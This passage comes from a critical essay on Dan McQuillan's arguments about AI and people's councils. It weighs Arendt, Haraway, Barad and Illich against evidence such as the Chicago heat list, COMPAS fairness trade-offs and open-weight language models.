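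Only that second use fits Arendt. She wrote of Eichmann's "inability to think", but the Hannah Arendt Center's *Irony as an Antidote to Thoughtlessness* (2013) reads her as saying that he could have thought and did not. Blaming him depends on his having had that ability. Menke adds that a court can justly judge only someone who is capable of judging, which is why Eichmann's normality mattered so much at the trial. Nobody can put a tumour classifier on trial, and calling it thoughtless adds nothing to saying that it minimises a function. It can also draw attention away from whoever chose to act on the result. The description is also out of date, because a current language model can list objections to an instruction and the likely consequences of following it. An official who ignores that list is still as thoughtless as before.

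In the 2023 article McQuillan credits Arendt with the phrase "institutional thoughtlessness", but it comes from prison research. Crawley (2005) used it in *Institutional Thoughtlessness in Prisons and Its Impacts on the Day-to-Day Prison Lives*, a study of men aged 65 and over in English and Welsh prisons. Without meaning any harm, staff overlooked things like reduced mobility or a greater need for warmth. The phrase suits McQuillan's welfare cases rather well, because it describes a fault in routines designed for somebody else. However, it has little to do with genocide, and confusing it with Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness makes ordinary neglect sound like complicity in mass murder.

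### Do officials defer to the score?

McQuillan's main example of thoughtlessness is the Chicago heat list. Officials answered the charge of racism by pointing to the mathematics, using a calculation to avoid thinking about the criticism. It is less clear what officers did with the list.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, researchers at the RAND Corporation, evaluated the 2013 pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people not on it, and the city's homicides with the earlier trend. The pilot did not reduce homicides in the city. People on the list were no less likely than the others to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Commanders had received little direction on what to do with the names.

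Many officers seem to have done little with the list, and if the researchers' suggestion is right, others used a programme meant to prevent shootings to find suspects. These officers were not simply obeying a machine, but using the list to find suspects would still be thoughtless in Arendt's sense, since a person on it might have been the next shooting victim. However, the two matched groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

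Experiments only partly support McQuillan. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, confirmed this, but found that people were more willing to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but it found no effect of stereotypes either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers think this had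 made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results count against the idea that a number from a computer is especially likely to stop people thinking. They don't show what happens in a busy office, where an official may have two minutes for each case and must explain any departure from the score to a manager. The second experiment also suggests that officials may examine a score critically when it surprises them but accept it when it confirms a prejudice, a danger that McQuillan's account of passive staff leaves out.

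### Action and the Hungarian councils

Arendt's alternative to thoughtless routine is action. *The Human Condition* (1958) distinguishes it from labour, which meets bodily needs and never ends, and from work, which produces lasting things. To act is to begin something new among other people. Ziarek stresses that nobody can do this alone, because an action gets its meaning from those who respond to it and tell its story. Arendt contrasts purposeful human activity with automatic processes, which run by themselves and are beyond deliberate interference. She thought these processes were becoming more common in modern society.

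McQuillan sees machine learning as a process of this kind, because acting on its predictions supplies data for the next ones. He quotes Arendt's remark that a new beginning happens "against the overwhelming odds of statistical laws and their probability", and treats action as the opposite of the patterns that a model is built to find. This overstates the opposition, because a 60% chance of re-arrest also implies that four in ten such defendants will not be re-arrested. The judge, not the model, rules out that outcome by treating the 60% as a settled fact about the person.

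Arendt's main modern example of action was Hungary in 1956. That October, people rose against Soviet domination and within days set up councils in workplaces and neighbourhoods, without a party to direct them. The councils began to coordinate with one another. Soviet troops crushed the rising in November, although some workers' councils continued to strike for several more weeks. Arendt added a chapter on the revolution to the 1958 edition of *Origins*, so the book McQuillan neglects is also a source for the part of her thought he relies on most.

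In *On Revolution* (1963), Arendt argued that councils went wrong when they tried to manage factories, because management needs expertise while politics needs debate among equals. This is a problem for McQuillan, who wants councils to deal with borders, education and social care, because she would have called much of that work administration. He can reasonably answer that a risk score looks administrative only because somebody has already made a political choice in designing it.

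### The choice inside a bail score

COMPAS, the Northpointe software described earlier, contains such a choice. Black and white defendants with the same score had much the same risk of reoffending, yet among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high rating. A simplified example that reproduces ProPublica's percentages shows how both can be true. Suppose police re-arrest 500 of 1,000 Black defendants and 400 of 1,000 white defendants, and in each group 60% of those rated risky are re-arrested.

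| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated risky | 525 | 330 |
| Rated risky and re-arrested | 315 (60%) | 198 (60%) |
| Rated risky but not re-arrested | 210 | 132 |
| All those not re-arrested | 500 | 600 |
| Share of these rated risky | 42% | 22% |

The court could bring the 42% down to 22% by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would have to cut the number wrongly rated risky from 210 to 110. But the same score would then lead to different treatment according to race, and the court would release more people who will be re-arrested. It could instead lower the threshold for white defendants until their rate also reached 42%, but that would wrongly rate another 120 people as risky and help nobody. It could also stop using the scores.

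No one can calculate how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented offence, so McQuillan wants the people affected to discuss it. The figures justify that discussion, but they don't show that it should happen in a people's council. A legislature could hold it too, and a council might well choose the standard that suits its majority.

### What a people's council could do

In the 2018 proposal, people would set up councils wherever automated decisions affect them severely. McQuillan models these on the popular assemblies of ancient Athens, with an equal say for everyone present. Councils working on the same subject would join together by sending recallable deputies to regional councils. In *Non-Fascist AI* he adds that councils should decide by consensus and question how institutions have defined a problem as well as how they solve it. A council might ask why an agency predicts which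 tenants will fall into arrears instead of examining why rents are so high.

McQuillan offers two precedents. The first is patients' councils, which came out of the movement of mental health service users. Psychiatrists had treated these people as collections of symptoms, and the councils got their own accounts considered alongside the professional ones. The second is the Lucas Plan, an alternative corporate plan that shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, drew up in 1976 after consulting their members. It proposed socially useful products, including heat pumps, wind turbines, solar cells and hybrid power packs for vehicles. Management rejected the plan, though many of its ideas later came into common use.

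Both precedents show that people without official expertise can contribute knowledge that experts lack. Robodebt suggests how this might work with an automated system. Claimants who met and compared their letters could have seen early on that they had all received the same faulty calculation. But noticing this would not have stopped the letters, which kept coming after tribunal rulings. The shop stewards at Lucas had good designs and an organised workforce, but could not make the company build anything.

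In the book, McQuillan calls the councils a "counter-power" that would unite workers and communities in movements able to interrupt AI. He points to protests by employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and to residents of Chandler, Arizona, who blocked Waymo's self-driving vans and threw rocks at them. After a van nearly hit her child, one mother complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in the area in 2020.

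A council would need some way of making an agency stop using a system. The law could require officials to suspend the system while a council reviewed it, but McQuillan expects little from legal remedies. Otherwise the council would depend on staff refusing to run the system, as Hungarian workers refused to work when they went on strike. If decisions required consensus, one determined member could block any decision and leave the existing system running. McQuillan also does not settle who counts as affected. In a dispute over bail, that could include defendants in jail, who cannot attend, and victims of released defendants, who may want a lower threshold for detention than the other members do.

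## Haraway, Barad and Illich: situated knowledge and limits on tools

McQuillan argues for people's councils on the assumption that the people affected by a system know things its designers have missed. He bases this assumption on feminist studies of science, first Haraway's and Harding's and then Barad's. He takes criteria from Illich for deciding which tools a society should limit, and he has applied them more severely as his hopes for a better kind of machine learning have faded.

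### The god trick

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway criticised scientists for writing as if they saw the world from no particular place. She called this "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Every observer has a body, instruments and a history, which make some things visible and hide others. Haraway wanted scientists to admit where they were looking from and answer for it, which she thought would make their work more objective. She also rejected the view that all accounts are equally good, because people who hold it don't have to answer for any of them.

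McQuillan applied this criticism to big data in 2016, beginning with satellite images, which American officials used to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software converts sensor voltages into pixels, then uses other measurements or models to correct for light that the atmosphere absorbs and scatters, though the results look like plain photographs. He argues that a risk score also depends on many choices that its users do not see. The Iraq example is weaker than it looks, because atmospheric correction makes a picture more accurate, and the worst errors were in what officials said the pictures showed.

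McQuillan also compares machine learning to paranoia, since both find meaning in coincidences. Google engineers once fed a neural network's half-formed interpretations of an image back into it, and it filled the picture with dog-pigs and fish-camels. McQuillan expects predictions about people to reinforce themselves in the same way. Engineers can guard against coincidence by testing a model on cases left out of its training, but this fails when the new cases come from the same skewed source, as they do with arrest records.

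### Research that starts from the edges

The philosopher Sandra Harding thought the usual standard of objectivity was too weak, because scientists who share an assumption will not notice it however carefully they check one another's results. Her "strong objectivity" requires them to also examine those shared assumptions, by starting research from the lives of people whom the main institutions serve badly. This approach is called standpoint theory.

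In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, McQuillan uses both thinkers against a belief he considers very old, that mathematics reveals a truer world behind the one we experience. He traces it through Copernicus, who was drawn to his first, simple system by its symmetry, even though it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. The comparison is strained, because an engineer who only wants good predictions doesn't need to believe in a truer world, and McQuillan himself later called machine learning instrumentalist. His argument needs only the narrower claim that institutions trust a score more than the person it describes.

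None of these critics rejects empirical methods. McQuillan writes that data science can produce valid statements about the world, and he gives an example of standpoint theory in a laboratory. A researcher who studied hormones and the brain said that "there is not a feminist way to pipette", but Harding's work led her to question a research programme that might have justified high doses of melatonin as a contraceptive. Her standpoint changed which experiments she ran. She studied melatonin's other effects on the brain and on cells, and relied on the results to build a case against that use.

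He contrasts her with the organisers of the Human Genome Diversity Project, who planned to collect DNA from peoples around the world. The organisers were among the most socially progressive biologists of their day, yet indigenous groups and anthropologists forced them to stop. The organisers had not expected anyone to ask who had the authority to define human groups.

This approach, applied to a score that predicts child abuse, would start with the parents. They might explain that they missed the appointments on their record because a clinic had moved. But an abused child also has a standpoint, which may conflict with the parents'. Haraway warned that the viewpoints of oppressed people are not innocent. Disadvantage is a good reason to ask people what they know, but their answers still need checking.

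### From quantum measurement to the "risky family"

McQuillan complains that standpoint theory stays "largely at the level of critique" and has barely affected most scientific practice. He wants a theory that treats data science as something people do to the world and could therefore do differently. He finds it in *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007) by Karen Barad, who trained as a theoretical physicist.

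Barad begins with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Suppose an electron passes through a slit in a plate. If the plate is bolted to the bench, the slit fixes the electron's position, but the bench absorbs the recoil and nobody can work out the electron's momentum. If the plate hangs on springs, its recoil reveals the momentum, but the slit no longer has a precise position. No arrangement gives both. Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty relation sets the limit:

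Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx is the spread in position, Δp the spread in momentum and ħ a very small constant of nature. Bohr concluded that "position" has a meaning only within an arrangement that can measure it, so the electron in the second experiment has no definite position to find. He therefore thought physicists should describe the object and the apparatus together, as one "phenomenon".

Barad then adds Foucault's apparatus, the mix of institutions, rules and ideas. Foucault held that such arrangements help to produce the kinds of people studied within them, as prisons helped to produce "the delinquent". For Barad, an apparatus is both physical and conceptual. The word "interaction" suggests that two things exist separately and then meet, so Barad writes "intra-action" to mean that observer and observed become separate through the practice. Each apparatus draws a boundary that gives some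 properties a definite form and excludes others. Barad calls the theory agential realism because the phenomena are material and people can take part in redrawing the boundaries.

The child-abuse score is an example of this. An agency first decides what will count as abuse, perhaps a finding that a social worker records within five years. Its database mostly covers families who use public services and has little on those who pay for private help. When a manager sets a threshold, some households become "risky families", a category that did not exist before. A social worker visits, the parents become guarded, and the worker's note about their manner goes into the data for the next version of the score. In an essay on welfare bureaucracy, McQuillan describes SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as a similar case. Officials used it only in poor neighbourhoods, and an analyst set the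 range of scores that counted as a risk.

Social workers' visits distort the records of neglect, as police patrols distort crime records. Suppose neglect occurs in 50 of every 1,000 families in each of two districts, and social workers discover 80% of cases where they visit and 20% where they don't. If they follow a model and visit only the first district, the records will show 40 cases per 1,000 families there and 10 in the second, and the next model will rate the first district four times as risky.

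The example supports McQuillan's criticism of the score but also shows a limit of Barad's theory. The records are misleading only because there were 50 cases in each district, whatever anyone measured. Barad could reply that "neglect" is a boundary somebody drew, and that the count would change if it included children in unheated homes. That reply is fair for heating but weak for a broken arm, because the agency doesn't create the injury. It does create the category of the risky family, and may distort the evidence about it.

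To learn how much a score detects and how much it produces, researchers would have to score families and then leave them alone. New Zealand officials proposed such a study on newborn babies, but the responsible minister stopped it in 2015, objecting that the children were not "lab-rats". McQuillan took his example of the hurried social worker from news coverage of that study.

### Does the argument need the physics?

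In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan calls Bohr's conclusion "an irrefutable experimental result at a quantum level". Experiments have confirmed the predictions of quantum mechanics extremely well, but Bohr's view is one of several interpretations that fit those predictions. In the theory David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality, and measurement has no special role. Historians also dispute Barad's reading of Bohr, who often seemed to discuss what physicists can say more than what exists.

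McQuillan is partly right, because experiments have ruled out the most obvious alternative. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered pairs of particles that carry fixed answers to every possible measurement and cannot affect each other faster than light. If experimenters choose their measurements independently, a particular combination of the correlations between the results cannot exceed 2 for such pairs. Quantum mechanics allows it to reach 2√2, about 2.83. Experimenters have repeatedly measured values above 2, including in 2015 tests that closed the main loopholes. Bohm's theory is consistent with these results because it allows instant influence at a distance, but even in that theory, the results of most measurements other than position depend on the apparatus.

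None of this says much about families. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, whose position is known to a thousandth of a millimetre, Heisenberg's relation gives a minimum uncertainty in speed of:

ħ / (2 · 70 · 0.000001) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second

At that speed the person would not move the width of an atom in the age of the universe.

Hollin and colleagues (2017), in *(Dis)entangling Barad*, see political strengths in Barad's work but find a tension in applying quantum physics to things on a human scale. They also object that researchers who use Barad have focused on how everything is entangled and neglected what each boundary excludes. They think Barad's attention to exclusion could be the most useful part of the theory.

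Both criticisms apply to McQuillan. He writes that the physics "parallels" Foucault's account of how power forms people, but a parallel is not evidence. He also urges people to act as if solidarity were a basic feature of existence, which doesn't help a council that can fund only one of two clinics. He is more convincing about exclusion, when he asks who decided what counts as a risky family and what they left out. That argument requires only Foucault and the ordinary observation that people change when institutions classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a "looping effect" and explained it without quantum mechanics.

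### Humanism and ranking by intelligence

In the 2021 chapter, McQuillan also uses Barad to question the category of "the human". He expects people whom AI has treated as data to demand recognition as human beings, but he warns against putting the demand that way. Humanists have traditionally defined people by their reason and moral choice, and set them above the rest of nature. This let colonisers treat those they judged less rational as less than human. Ranking people by intelligence became central to race science and was used to justify forced sterilisation. McQuillan thinks AI researchers keep the same ranking when they describe machine intelligence as advancing towards human intelligence. If Barad is right, human practices create the boundary around "the human", so nobody can defend it as a fact of nature.

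The history is accurate, but it covers only part of humanism. The idea that everyone has equal rights, whatever their abilities, is also humanist, and it is the best argument against the pandemic triage rules that McQuillan condemns. Barad's theory can show that eugenicists drew a boundary but not that they were wrong to draw it. Measuring how well a person or system performs a task also implies nothing about worth unless someone adds the premise that worth depends on performance.

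McQuillan's practical proposal doesn't depend on this philosophy. He points out that child abuse is highly correlated with poverty and drug abuse, and would spend the money on reducing poverty and providing drug treatment instead of predicting which parents will be abusive. Here he relies on a correlation, as he criticises AI for doing, and he needs evidence that extra income reduces abuse. Cancian, Yang and Slack reported some in 2013, from an experiment in Wisconsin that let some mothers keep all the child support that fathers paid and others only part of it. Those who kept it all were about 10% less likely to be the subject of a maltreatment report that the authorities took up.

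### Illich on tools and their limits

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) asks when a tool stops serving the people who use it. He counts schools, hospitals and laws as tools, along with drills and cars, because people design all of them for a purpose.

Illich thinks large institutions pass two thresholds, which he calls watersheds. Medicine reached the first around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better-than-even chance of effective treatment from a trained doctor. It passed the second in the mid-1950s, when medical care was creating new kinds of illness and people had lost the ability to look after one another. Transport followed the same course. Trains and cars saved time at first, but cities spread out to suit them and people spent more time travelling than they had saved.

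Illich calls one result of this a "radical monopoly", in which a whole type of product, rather than a single brand, becomes so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it. A city built for cars, for example, is useless to someone on foot. Housing is another example. In 1945, people had built 32% of one-family homes in Massachusetts themselves or taken full responsibility for the building. By 1970 the share had fallen to 11%, although better tools and materials had made the job easier. Illich blames building codes, mortgage rules, unions and markets.

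Illich calls the opposite condition conviviality, which he defines as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". A tool is convivial if anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. Using it should not require a certificate or prevent others from using it equally, and nobody should be obliged to use it. Illich's examples include hand tools, the postal service and the telephone. Multilane highways and compulsory school systems are not convivial, no matter who owns them, even a workers' commune.

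Illich proposes "negative design criteria" rather than a blueprint for good tools. These are limits that rule out tools that threaten survival, justice or people's freedom to define their own work, and he wants them set through political debate, not by experts. "Counterfoil research" would inform that debate. Its tasks would be to detect early signs that a tool is becoming destructive and to design tools that keep different human needs in balance.

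The scheme's weakness is that Illich had no reliable way to locate the second threshold. Americans have gained about nine years of life expectancy since the mid-1950s, partly through better treatment of heart disease. He also predicted that feeding the hungry would lead to worse starvation by 1985, but world food production grew faster than population. A limit set in 1973 based on his evidence could have led to many deaths. Radical monopoly is a more dependable idea, because anyone can check whether people still have another way to meet the need.

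### From convivial algorithms to decomputing

McQuillan was hopeful about machine learning when he drew on Illich in 2016. He wrote that it "can become a convivial technology" if it gives people confidence in their own ability to solve problems. He saw studies of biased algorithms as the start of counterfoil research, though he thought they lacked Illich's vision of a better society. In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* he called for "machine learning for the people". His model was Graph Commons, a Turkish project that lets people without mathematical training map networks of power. The project grew out of a map of the business and political connections behind the redevelopment of Gezi Park in Istanbul. It is a good example of convivial software, but it draws networks rather than using machine learning.

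By June 2025 McQuillan was using the same book, *Tools for Conviviality*, to argue for refusing AI. In a Goldsmiths seminar, *The role of the University is to resist AI*, McQuillan (2025) asks what kind of tool AI is. He says that fifty years of neoliberalism have made education standardised and mechanical, so it is no surprise that students hand their thinking over to machines. Illich is an awkward ally for this argument because he thought schools taught people to accept an institution's measure of what they know. He would have objected to much of the university even if it had banned AI.

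Decomputing extends the refusal beyond universities. In his essay on the Department of Government Efficiency, McQuillan defines decomputing as combining degrowth, a movement that wants rich societies to stop pursuing economic growth, with critical thinking about the politics of technology. Local assemblies would oppose new data centres, which compete with residents for electricity and water. People's councils would judge technologies using Illich's criteria and a later version of them, Andrea Vetter's *Matrix of Convivial Technologies*, with questions such as how a technology affects relations between people. McQuillan's example of what might follow is the occupied GKN factory in Italy, where workers switched from making axles to making cargo bikes and solar panels.

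In the abstract of *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan lists "a convivial approach to technology" among the sources of decomputing and argues that campaigns for national control of digital technology help the far right. Illich's work supports him on ownership, since a harmful tool stays harmful when a government buys it. In the abstract of his March 2026 talk, McQuillan returns to Haraway's ideas, calling for tools that centre "interdependence and situatedness".

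McQuillan could defend his change of view with Illich's theory. Illich thought a tool could be useful at one size and destructive at another, and the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power than those of 2016. But small models still exist, and McQuillan's earlier hopes could apply to them.

### A language model on a laptop

An open-weight model is a useful test because anyone with a suitable computer can run the trained weights its developer has published. Suppose a tenant uses one on a laptop to draft letters to a landlord. The tenant chooses the purpose, needs no certificate and can ignore the model for months. Using it doesn't stop a neighbour from running a copy. The developer cannot read the letters or cut off access to the downloaded copy. But the tenant needs a fairly good computer, and the largest models require machines that few people own.

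The model does less well on how it is made and repaired. Only organisations with a great deal of computing power can train a leading model from scratch. The tenant can adjust one with further training but would struggle to learn why it gave bad advice. Illich made a similar complaint about modern cars, which could no longer be fixed with pliers and screwdrivers. Yet he accepted the telephone, which depends on advanced engineering and central administration, and said that excluding all large tools would be a mistake. A more serious difference is that a developer's training affects every letter the model drafts, whereas a telephone company does not influence what callers say.

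Whether the tenant can do without it depends on what other people do. If landlords start sending long legal letters written by AI, tenants may need a model to answer them, and an open licence will not prevent that. This would be a radical monopoly even if everyone ran their own copy.

Some of Illich's readers are more hopeful about computers. *Conviviality in computational science* (2026) defines convivial technology as technology that users shape to their own needs, free from control by companies or governments. Lee Felsenstein, who designed one of the first portable computers, said Illich's book influenced his work. In *Deschooling Society* (1971), Illich himself proposed a computer network to match people who wanted to learn the same thing.

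A university could follow this approach by letting students run and modify open models while guaranteeing that nobody has to use AI to get a degree. McQuillan would have to show that even this arrangement harms students. He asks people's councils to apply Illich's criteria, but he also says the councils "collectivize the refusal of AI", which decides the answer before they meet. A council free to decide for itself might well reject a new data centre but let the tenant keep the laptop model.
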